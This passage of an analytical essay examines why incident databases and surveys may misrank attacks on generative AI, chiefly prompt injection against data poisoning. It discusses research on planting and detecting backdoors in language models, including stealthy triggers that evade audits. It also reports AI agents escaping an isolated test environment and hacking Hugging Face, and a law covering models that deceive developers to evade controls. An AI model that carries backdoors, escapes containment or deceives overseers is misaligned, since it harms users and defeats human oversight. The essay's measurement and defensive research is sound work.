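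The explanation also works better for harms than for vulnerabilities. Good defences prevent harm, but security teams that worry about prompt injection also look for the flaws that allow it. Publishing those flaws adds records to the kind of database OWASP used, so more effort should mean more vulnerability records, at least for a while. How much this matters depends on how many of the 7,714 records came from vulnerability databases, which the accounts don't specify.

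People involved in OWASP's work also disagree about how well the defences work. Advait Patel, who created one of its security tools, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign the defences are working. Wilson said attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. Both could be right if the defences mainly limit what a model can do after an attacker has fooled it, as OWASP recommends.

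Defences may also reduce the number of poisoning incidents recorded. Developers filter web text and check where their data came from, so they may catch most of the poison before it reaches a model. If so, a low count would understate how often attackers try poisoning. We therefore can't use the effect of defences to decide which attack is more common unless someone measures that effect for both.

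If OWASP is right, the defences prevent most prompt injection incidents. Its explanation therefore supports ranking prompt injection first by danger or by number of attempts, but not by number of incidents.

### Injections recorded under another name

The classifiers may also have filed prompt injections under their consequences. Suppose hidden text in a PDF makes the insurer's chatbot email a customer's policy to a stranger. The attack starts with prompt injection, works because the chatbot has permission to send emails (excessive agency), and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information. If the insurer announced only the leak, a classifier couldn't know that prompt injection had caused it.

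It is unclear whether OWASP's classifiers could assign several categories to one record. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) did allow this in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, their study of GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages. A keyword search found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. The researchers removed 35 about unrelated packages, then drew a random sample of 100 from the rest.

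Two researchers independently labelled each advisory with as many of OWASP's 2025 categories as applied, then settled their disagreements. Their initial agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. (This measure is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

Supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption had 17 each, improper output handling had 12, and data and model poisoning had 7. One advisory concerned vector and embedding weaknesses, and none concerned system prompt leakage or misinformation. The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had more than one label.

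Of the 18 advisories labeled as prompt injection, ten also had the label for excessive agency and ten had the label for improper output handling, which means using a model's output without checking it. Seven had both, so about 13 of the 18 had at least one. If the researchers had allowed only one label per advisory and preferred these two over prompt injection, the prompt injection count would have fallen to about 5. That is fewer than the 7 for poisoning, although some of those seven also had second labels and might have moved.

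This doesn't show that OWASP's classifiers made the same choice, but that choice would greatly lower the count of prompt injections even if nobody had any defences.

Someone who sorted the advisories by GitHub's labels could also mistake injections for familiar software bugs, because the labels describe the defect in the code and don't record whether a language model was involved. Five of the injection advisories were labeled as command injection, an older flaw in which software runs an attacker's text as a command. Another four were labeled as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code.

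### What the 18 to 7 result is worth

The gap between prompt injection and poisoning in the sample of 100 advisories is probably too large to be due to chance. The sample provides the best comparison of the two in a single set of records, but it covers vulnerabilities rather than attacks.

The comparison probably also favours prompt injection. A package's maintainers publish an advisory when they find a flaw in its code. If a contractor secretly edited the insurer's customer-service transcripts, there might be no such flaw, and so no advisory.

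However, the seven poisoning advisories may include few cases of poisoning in the narrow sense. Shifat and colleagues say the advisories mainly concern retrieval components. Four were also officially labeled as unsafe deserialization, a flaw that can let an attacker run code by getting software to load a hostile file. Such an attack is closer to ordinary malware in a model file than to corrupted training data.

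Supply-chain problems had more than twice as many advisories as any other category, and they also ranked first in IBM's 2025 survey. But the researchers used this category for many kinds of flaw in connected software, including missing password checks.

### The mix of records affects the order

Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data, but none of the 100 GitHub advisories concerned it. GitHub advisories cover flaws in software packages, not wrong answers from chatbots. Most of OWASP's misinformation cases presumably came from the database of AI harms.

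Many of those cases have no attacker. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security company's commentary, describes them as failures in which the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. They belong in a list of risks, but including them can lower an attack's rank even if the attack is just as common.

The proportion of records from each database could change the order of the risks even if the attacks stayed the same. As a partly invented example, suppose that 18 percent of vulnerability records concern prompt injection and none concern misinformation, as in the GitHub sample, while in the harm database 1 percent concern prompt injection and 30 percent misinformation. If half of the combined records come from each source, misinformation leads with 15 percent, against 9.5 percent for prompt injection. If 90 percent come from vulnerability databases, prompt injection leads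 with 16.3 percent, against 3 percent for misinformation.

### Three databases with different rules

The AI Incident Database, MITRE's ATLAS and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents are all public, but they collect different kinds of cases.

| Database | What it includes | How its cases can be sorted | What one entry can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and alleged harms, submitted by the public and experts | By type of risk, intent, severity and other features, using MIT's classifier | One event or a long-running practice |
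| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Real attacks and demonstrations | By the attacker's tactics and techniques | One attack that used several techniques |
| OECD monitor | Events described in published articles | As incidents or hazards, and by type of harm | One event, a campaign or a survey |

The AI Incident Database includes a case in which language models reportedly invented the names of software packages. Some of these names later appeared in public repositories, and developers downloaded one such package more than 15,000 times. An attacker could register an invented name and put malware in the package. That attack would rely on the model's ordinary mistakes, so it needn't involve poisoning, prompt injection or extraction.

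Another entry records an allegation that Meta trained a model on a dataset containing 191,000 pirated books. The allegation involves training data but not corruption of it, so someone counting poisoning cases by searching for "training data" could wrongly include it.

MIT uses a language model to classify the database's reports. It warns that the reports vary in quality and that voluntary reporting leads to some sampling bias. The largest group in its breakdown is "malicious actors", followed by safety problems and failures of AI systems. "Malicious actors" can include a criminal who clones somebody's voice with AI, which is not an attack on a model, so the size of the group doesn't show how common attacks on models are. The groups also don't separate poisoning from prompt injection.

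ATLAS is better suited to the comparison because it classifies what the attacker did. But its case studies were not designed to be a representative sample. They include Tay and VirusTotal, which ATLAS treats as real incidents, and PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. Counting all three as poisoning incidents gives a total of three, but only one remains if the count requires both a real attacker and evidence that corrupted data changed a model. ATLAS can also list one attack under several techniques, as it did with Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" buttons, so totals by technique can exceed the number of attacks.

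An entry in the OECD monitor does not necessarily describe a single attack. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps*, dated 1 July 2026, summarises a report by the security company Bitdefender, based on a survey of organisations. In the survey, 59.2 percent of respondents said they had experienced AI-driven social engineering (using AI to trick people) in the past 12 months. The monitor labels the entry an "AI incident" and gives an AI-generated explanation for the label.

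If 1,000 people had answered the survey, this one entry would represent at least 592 reported attacks. Most of them wouldn't belong in a count of attacks on generative systems because they target people, as deepfakes do. Nobody appears to have checked the respondents' answers. An analyst who treated the database as independent confirmation of the survey would count the same evidence twice.

The monitor's entry on Microsoft's discovery has a similar problem. It covers buttons from 31 companies but counts once, just as one customer's complaint about a chatbot would.

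### What happens when somebody merges the databases

The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) combines records from these three databases with software advisories, company reports and academic papers. Its June release had 7,725 entries, close to OWASP's 7,714, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

The dataset defines incidents very broadly, including real attacks, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and findings from security tests. It also has one entry for each type of probe in garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses. These entries describe tests that anyone can run, and they appear even if no company has been attacked.

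The garak entries probably overrepresent prompt attacks relative to poisoning. Garak tests a finished model by sending it prompts, so it can try hundreds of injections but can't corrupt the model's training data. The more such tests a dataset includes, the more common prompt injection will look.

Merging also requires deciding when two records describe the same event. The dataset's software merges records that share a vulnerability number, a source number or a web address, or that have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. It could count one attack twice if two reports had different titles and links, or count attacks on two companies as one if journalists gave them nearly the same headline.

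Filtering can reduce some of these problems. Each entry has a category, such as "real-world" or "research", and a label for whether it was "curated", "reviewed" or added automatically. For a fairer comparison, an analyst could keep only the curated real-world cases, remove those without an attacker, and read the rest to see how each attack began. Reading them would take time, but it is the only step that could identify a prompt injection when the record mentions only the leak.

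## Why can recorded counts rank attacks wrongly?

Recorded counts can rank attacks wrongly because some attacks are much more likely than others to end up in a database. Someone has to notice the attack, work out what kind it was, and make it public. If this happens for one prompt injection in 30 but only one data poisoning attack in 500, injection can have far more records and still be the rarer attack.

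As a formula:

recorded cases = attacks × chance of detection × chance of correct identification × chance of disclosure

Each chance applies only to attacks that passed the previous step. For example, the chance of disclosure is the share of detected and correctly identified attacks that somebody makes public. The recording probability is the product of the three chances. The table shows an invented example.

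| | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 500 |
| Chance of detection | 2% | 40% |
| Chance of correct identification | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of disclosure | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 2 | 16 |

Poisoning is twice as common as injection in this example. Its victims are also more willing to disclose it, but so few of them notice it that injection has eight times as many records.

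Dividing the recorded cases by the recording probability gives the number of attacks. Poisoning is therefore the more common attack if:

recorded poisonings ÷ recording probability of poisoning > recorded injections ÷ recording probability of injection

Rearranging gives a test:

recording probability of poisoning ÷ recording probability of injection < recorded poisonings ÷ recorded injections

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 16, or one eighth. The recording probabilities are 0.2 percent for poisoning and 3.2 percent for injection, so the left-hand side is one sixteenth and poisoning is more common. If the left-hand side had been one quarter, the same records would have meant that injection was twice as common as poisoning.

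The threshold can be easy to meet. In IBM's 2025 survey, about 12 companies reported data poisoning and 13 reported prompt injection. If all those reports were correct, poisoning would be the more common attack among the companies IBM studied if its victims were less than 92 percent as likely as injection victims to recognise and report the attack. But the formula leaves out false alarms, which can also reverse a ranking, as the surveys of companies showed.

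The test is also unreliable when the counts are very small. If there are 1,000 poisonings and each has a 0.2 percent chance of being recorded, there is about a 14 percent chance that none are recorded. The threshold would then be zero, and poisoning would fail the test however common it was.

Nobody can yet estimate the ratio of the two recording probabilities. To know what share of poisonings people record, we would need to know how many occurred, which is what the records are supposed to show. But researchers can measure parts of the ratio, and most of their work has been on detecting backdoors.

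### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary use may never reveal a backdoor, because the home insurer's policyholders are unlikely to type a trigger that only the attacker knows. Fine-tuning can also be a trigger, as in research that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. A supplier could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, and the insurer would then set off the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own transcripts.

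In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test how well an auditor could find triggers. They assumed that the auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison.

The most successful method was a brute-force search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they set off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

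However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, which a real auditor couldn't do. An auditor could try every token in the model's vocabulary, but that would work only for very short triggers. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and trying every pair takes about 86 billion. Three methods that build a trigger step by step produced general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

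Some models are so easy to jailbreak that the search can't pick out the trigger. In one, 97 percent of the random tokens set off the behaviour, and in another, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a weak model is suspicious anyway, so an auditor might reject it without finding the trigger. They consider their stealthiest backdoor to be one with no inserted trigger, which makes the model write negatively about a famous person whenever he comes up. An auditor who didn't already suspect that he was the target would have little reason to check what the model writes about him.

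Other methods have done better on smaller sets of models. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed a model's answer back to it as the next question, up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards the data used in fine-tuning, and sometimes reaches a trigger. This method doesn't require access to the parameters and found backdoors in five of six models.

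A single starting prompt found a backdoor 19.2 percent of the time, but the researchers used 20 prompts per model. If each prompt had an independent 19.2 percent chance, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The method still failed on one of the six models, which suggests that some backdoors are much harder to find than others. About 92 percent of the method's detections were correct, but all six models had backdoors. In a public repository where most models are clean, a larger share of detections would be false alarms.

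*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. On two small models, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method was less reliable when the attacker had trained the model to evade it. Other tokens could then rank above the trigger overall, although the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of the eight models tested this way.

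An auditor can also let a model write freely and hope that it repeats some of the poisoned data it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and the researchers already knew what to look for.

These results suggest that a skilled auditor with access to a model would find some backdoors. The chance of detection in the formula also depends on how many companies look for them, so these results aren't enough to calculate it. The insurer probably doesn't audit the model it rents. Prompt injection is easier to find afterwards, since the hidden command may still be in the PDF the fraudster sent.

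### Tracing bad behaviour to training data

Someone who notices a problem still has to identify the cause. If the insurer's chatbot starts saying that no policy covers storm damage, the cause could be a poisoned transcript, a false web page, a bad setting or an ordinary mistake. An employee can rule out the web page by reading what the chatbot retrieved, but to confirm the poisoned transcript she has to trace the answer to data the model was trained on, perhaps a year earlier.

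Engineers call this data attribution. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the suspicious examples, but doing this for every example in a large dataset would cost far too much. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review a shortcut that estimates the effect without retraining. Its usual form is:

influence of example z on answer a ≈ −∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

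Here L measures the model's error, and ∇L shows how that error changes as each parameter changes. H is a grid of numbers describing how ∇L changes, with one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A negative result means that giving z more weight in training would make the answer a more likely.

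The results also depend on choices the investigator makes. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes tests on a model trained to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Some harmless training examples contained the same trigger, and a good method should pick out only the poisoned ones. The researchers argue that how the investigator defines the behaviour to be explained is critical. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their preferred claim. A developer could do this to deny that poison caused a problem, or a critic could do it to blame a particular website.

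A clean copy of the model makes the job much easier. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three models on both clean and poisoned data. The planted backdoor worked more than 99 percent of the time in the poisoned versions and never in the clean ones. The insurer could make the same comparison for a model it had fine-tuned itself, but usually not for one it rents. Hughes and colleagues also note that attackers may have deleted the poisoned data.

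Knowing the trigger could also help confirm that a model has a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined patterns inside two models that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. The patterns separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they wouldn't show whether the backdoor came from poisoned data, an altered model file or the developer's own staff.

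### Attacks that come to light years later

A prompt injection usually takes effect within seconds of the model reading it, but poisoned data on a web page may take a year or more to reach customers and can then stay dormant even longer. An annual count of discoveries can therefore reflect old attacks more than current ones.

As a hypothetical example, if poisonings double every year and victims take two years to discover them, this year's discoveries come from a period when poisonings were a quarter as common. If victims discover injections at once, injection will look four times as common relative to poisoning as it really is, even if every attack eventually comes to light. Some attacks never will, since the insurer, for example, might replace its model after 18 months, leaving little reason to investigate the old one.

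### Reasons to speak or stay silent

A developer that finds poison in its training data may have to retrain a model, and customers may ask what else it missed. Few developers publish their training data, so the developer can usually keep quiet with little risk that an outsider will find the same evidence. A company that leaks data because of prompt injection also has reasons to stay silent, but customers whose data has leaked may complain publicly.

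Some people benefit from publicising attacks. A security researcher who finds a new prompt injection on a public website can publish it without permission, and a security company can use it to sell protection. Model developers publicised the copying of their models partly because doing so supported their political aims. These incentives probably make injection and extraction more likely to be recorded than poisoning, although a company that sells checks on training data would have good reason to publicise poisoning.

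A lawsuit against OpenAI gives a rare indication of how far public reports can undercount incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. California sued the company in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80.

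If that is right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of. No court has tested the claim, and a company spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI's effort to address such activity had been "extensive and transparent". The incidents involved agents misbehaving rather than anyone poisoning a model. The disclosed share could be much lower for poisoning, because outsiders are less likely to notice it than an attack on another company.

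### How many systems were exposed?

Even a complete list of attacks wouldn't show how likely a company is to suffer each one. That also depends on how many systems the attackers could have hit, and for how long:

rate = attacks ÷ (systems exposed × time exposed)

For example, suppose that 200 companies fine-tune their own models and suffer 10 poisonings in a year, while 10,000 companies run chatbots and suffer 100 injections. Injection has ten times as many cases, but there are 5 poisonings per 100 exposed companies and 1 injection per 100. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore faces a greater risk of poisoning than the raw counts suggest.

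Nobody knows how many systems are exposed. Fendley and colleagues report more than 250 million downloads of the four most popular models on Hugging Face. But the number of downloads can differ from the number of systems, because one company may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while another downloads it once and uses it to answer a million customers.

Exposure time is especially hard to define for poisoning. A chatbot is exposed to injection for as long as it accepts text from outsiders. A model is exposed to poisoning while its developer gathers data, some of which may have been online for ten years, and any poison then stays in the model for as long as people use it. The rate therefore depends on whether an analyst counts training runs, months of data collection or months of service.

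Shared models add another problem. If an attacker poisons one base model that 10,000 companies rent, this could count as one attack or as 10,000 affected companies. Perhaps the trigger reaches only 30 of those companies, which gives a third possible count. Now suppose that 5,000 other companies each suffer one successful prompt injection:

| What the analyst counts | Data poisoning | Prompt injection | Leader |
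|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 5,000 | Prompt injection |
| Companies whose system an attacker compromised | 10,000 | 5,000 | Data poisoning |
| Companies where the attack took effect | 30 | 5,000 | Prompt injection |

The count of affected companies would also be very unstable. If there is a 1 percent chance that somebody exposes the poisoned model, the expected number of recorded companies is 100. But the actual number will be either zero or 10,000, because one discovery would reveal every affected company.

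### Will reporting laws help?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents. These laws should lead companies to disclose more of the worst incidents, but they will do little to show which kind of attack is most common.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the largest AI companies are likely to have trained one, and a business that merely rents such a model has no duty to report. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

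- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in certain ways such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
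- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Very few attacks on generative AI would qualify under California's first AI safety law. A poisoned chatbot that misquotes insurance policies wouldn't, and copying a model through millions of queries probably wouldn't either. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state didn't consider even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face serious enough. OpenAI has since asked California to expand the law's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

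New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same computing threshold, but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lists the same four items for an incident report as California's law: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could mention poisoning in the description, but neither form has a field for the type of attack.

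The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents, and so must providers of "high-risk" systems, a category whose rules the EU is phasing in. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not home insurance, so the insurer's chatbot would probably fall outside it.

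| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What the public sees | Field for attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations), and providers of high-risk systems | Without undue delay for the models, generally 15 days for high-risk systems | The Act doesn't require publication of reports | None in the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | None |
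| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models with a link to New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | None so far |

Both American laws exempt the individual reports from public disclosure, so outside researchers couldn't classify the attacks themselves. The yearly summaries could break attacks down by type, but neither law requires this. New York could change this without a new law, because its regulator may impose "additional reporting or publication requirements" (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) think California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice).

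Better reporting would not change the other two chances in the formula. In the invented example at the start of this section, suppose a law raised the chance of disclosure to 100 percent for both attacks. The records would then show 10 poisonings and 160 injections. Recorded injections would outnumber recorded poisonings by sixteen to one, up from eight to one, although poisoning would still be twice as common.

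### Better ways to measure attacks

Researchers could get more comparable rates by choosing the systems first and then looking for attacks on them. For example, they might run 100 realistic insurance chatbots as decoys, called honeypots, for a year and log every attempt to inject commands or extract data. If they logged 600 injection attempts, the average rate would be one attempt per chatbot every two months.

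Decoys would mostly attract people who attack whatever they find. A fraudster with a claim at a particular insurer would attack that insurer instead. Decoys are also less suited to detecting poisoning, because an attacker has to believe that a model will learn from the data. Researchers could still invite users to rate a decoy's answers, or publish a dataset that anyone can edit, and count the hostile contributions.

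For poisoning, it would be better to audit samples of real training data, but this is hard for pre-training. If 250 of 500 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 5 percent chance of including one. Auditors would need to check about 6 million documents to have a 95 percent chance. They could improve their odds by concentrating on risky sources, such as domains that have recently changed owner, but they would then need to correct for the oversampling when calculating a rate.

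Fine-tuning data is much easier to audit. If a contractor had altered 300 of the insurer's 60,000 transcripts, a random sample of 600 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered transcript. Auditors could find the changes by comparing the sampled transcripts with the original recordings.

If an audit of 200 randomly chosen companies that fine-tune their own models found no poisoning, the true rate among such companies would probably be below 1.5 percent, assuming the auditors rarely missed any. That would be strong evidence against IO's figure of 26 percent, at least for poisoning of the companies' own data.

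Model providers could measure injection and extraction by pooling counts from their logs. Each would count attempts per million requests under shared definitions and publish the totals without revealing customers' messages. They would have to check samples by hand, because false alarms can outnumber real cases of a rare attack in logs, as in surveys. Providers that let customers fine-tune models could also check the data those customers upload for poisoning.

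Researchers can estimate how many attacks people miss by planting harmless ones. With the owners' permission, testers could secretly alter training records at 50 companies and send hidden commands to the chatbots of 50 others. If staff noticed the altered records at 4 companies and the hidden commands at 20, the estimated chances of detection would be 8 and 40 percent. With so few companies, the true figure for altered records could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent, and real attackers may be better at hiding than the testers. But the test would let researchers measure part of a ratio that they can now only guess.
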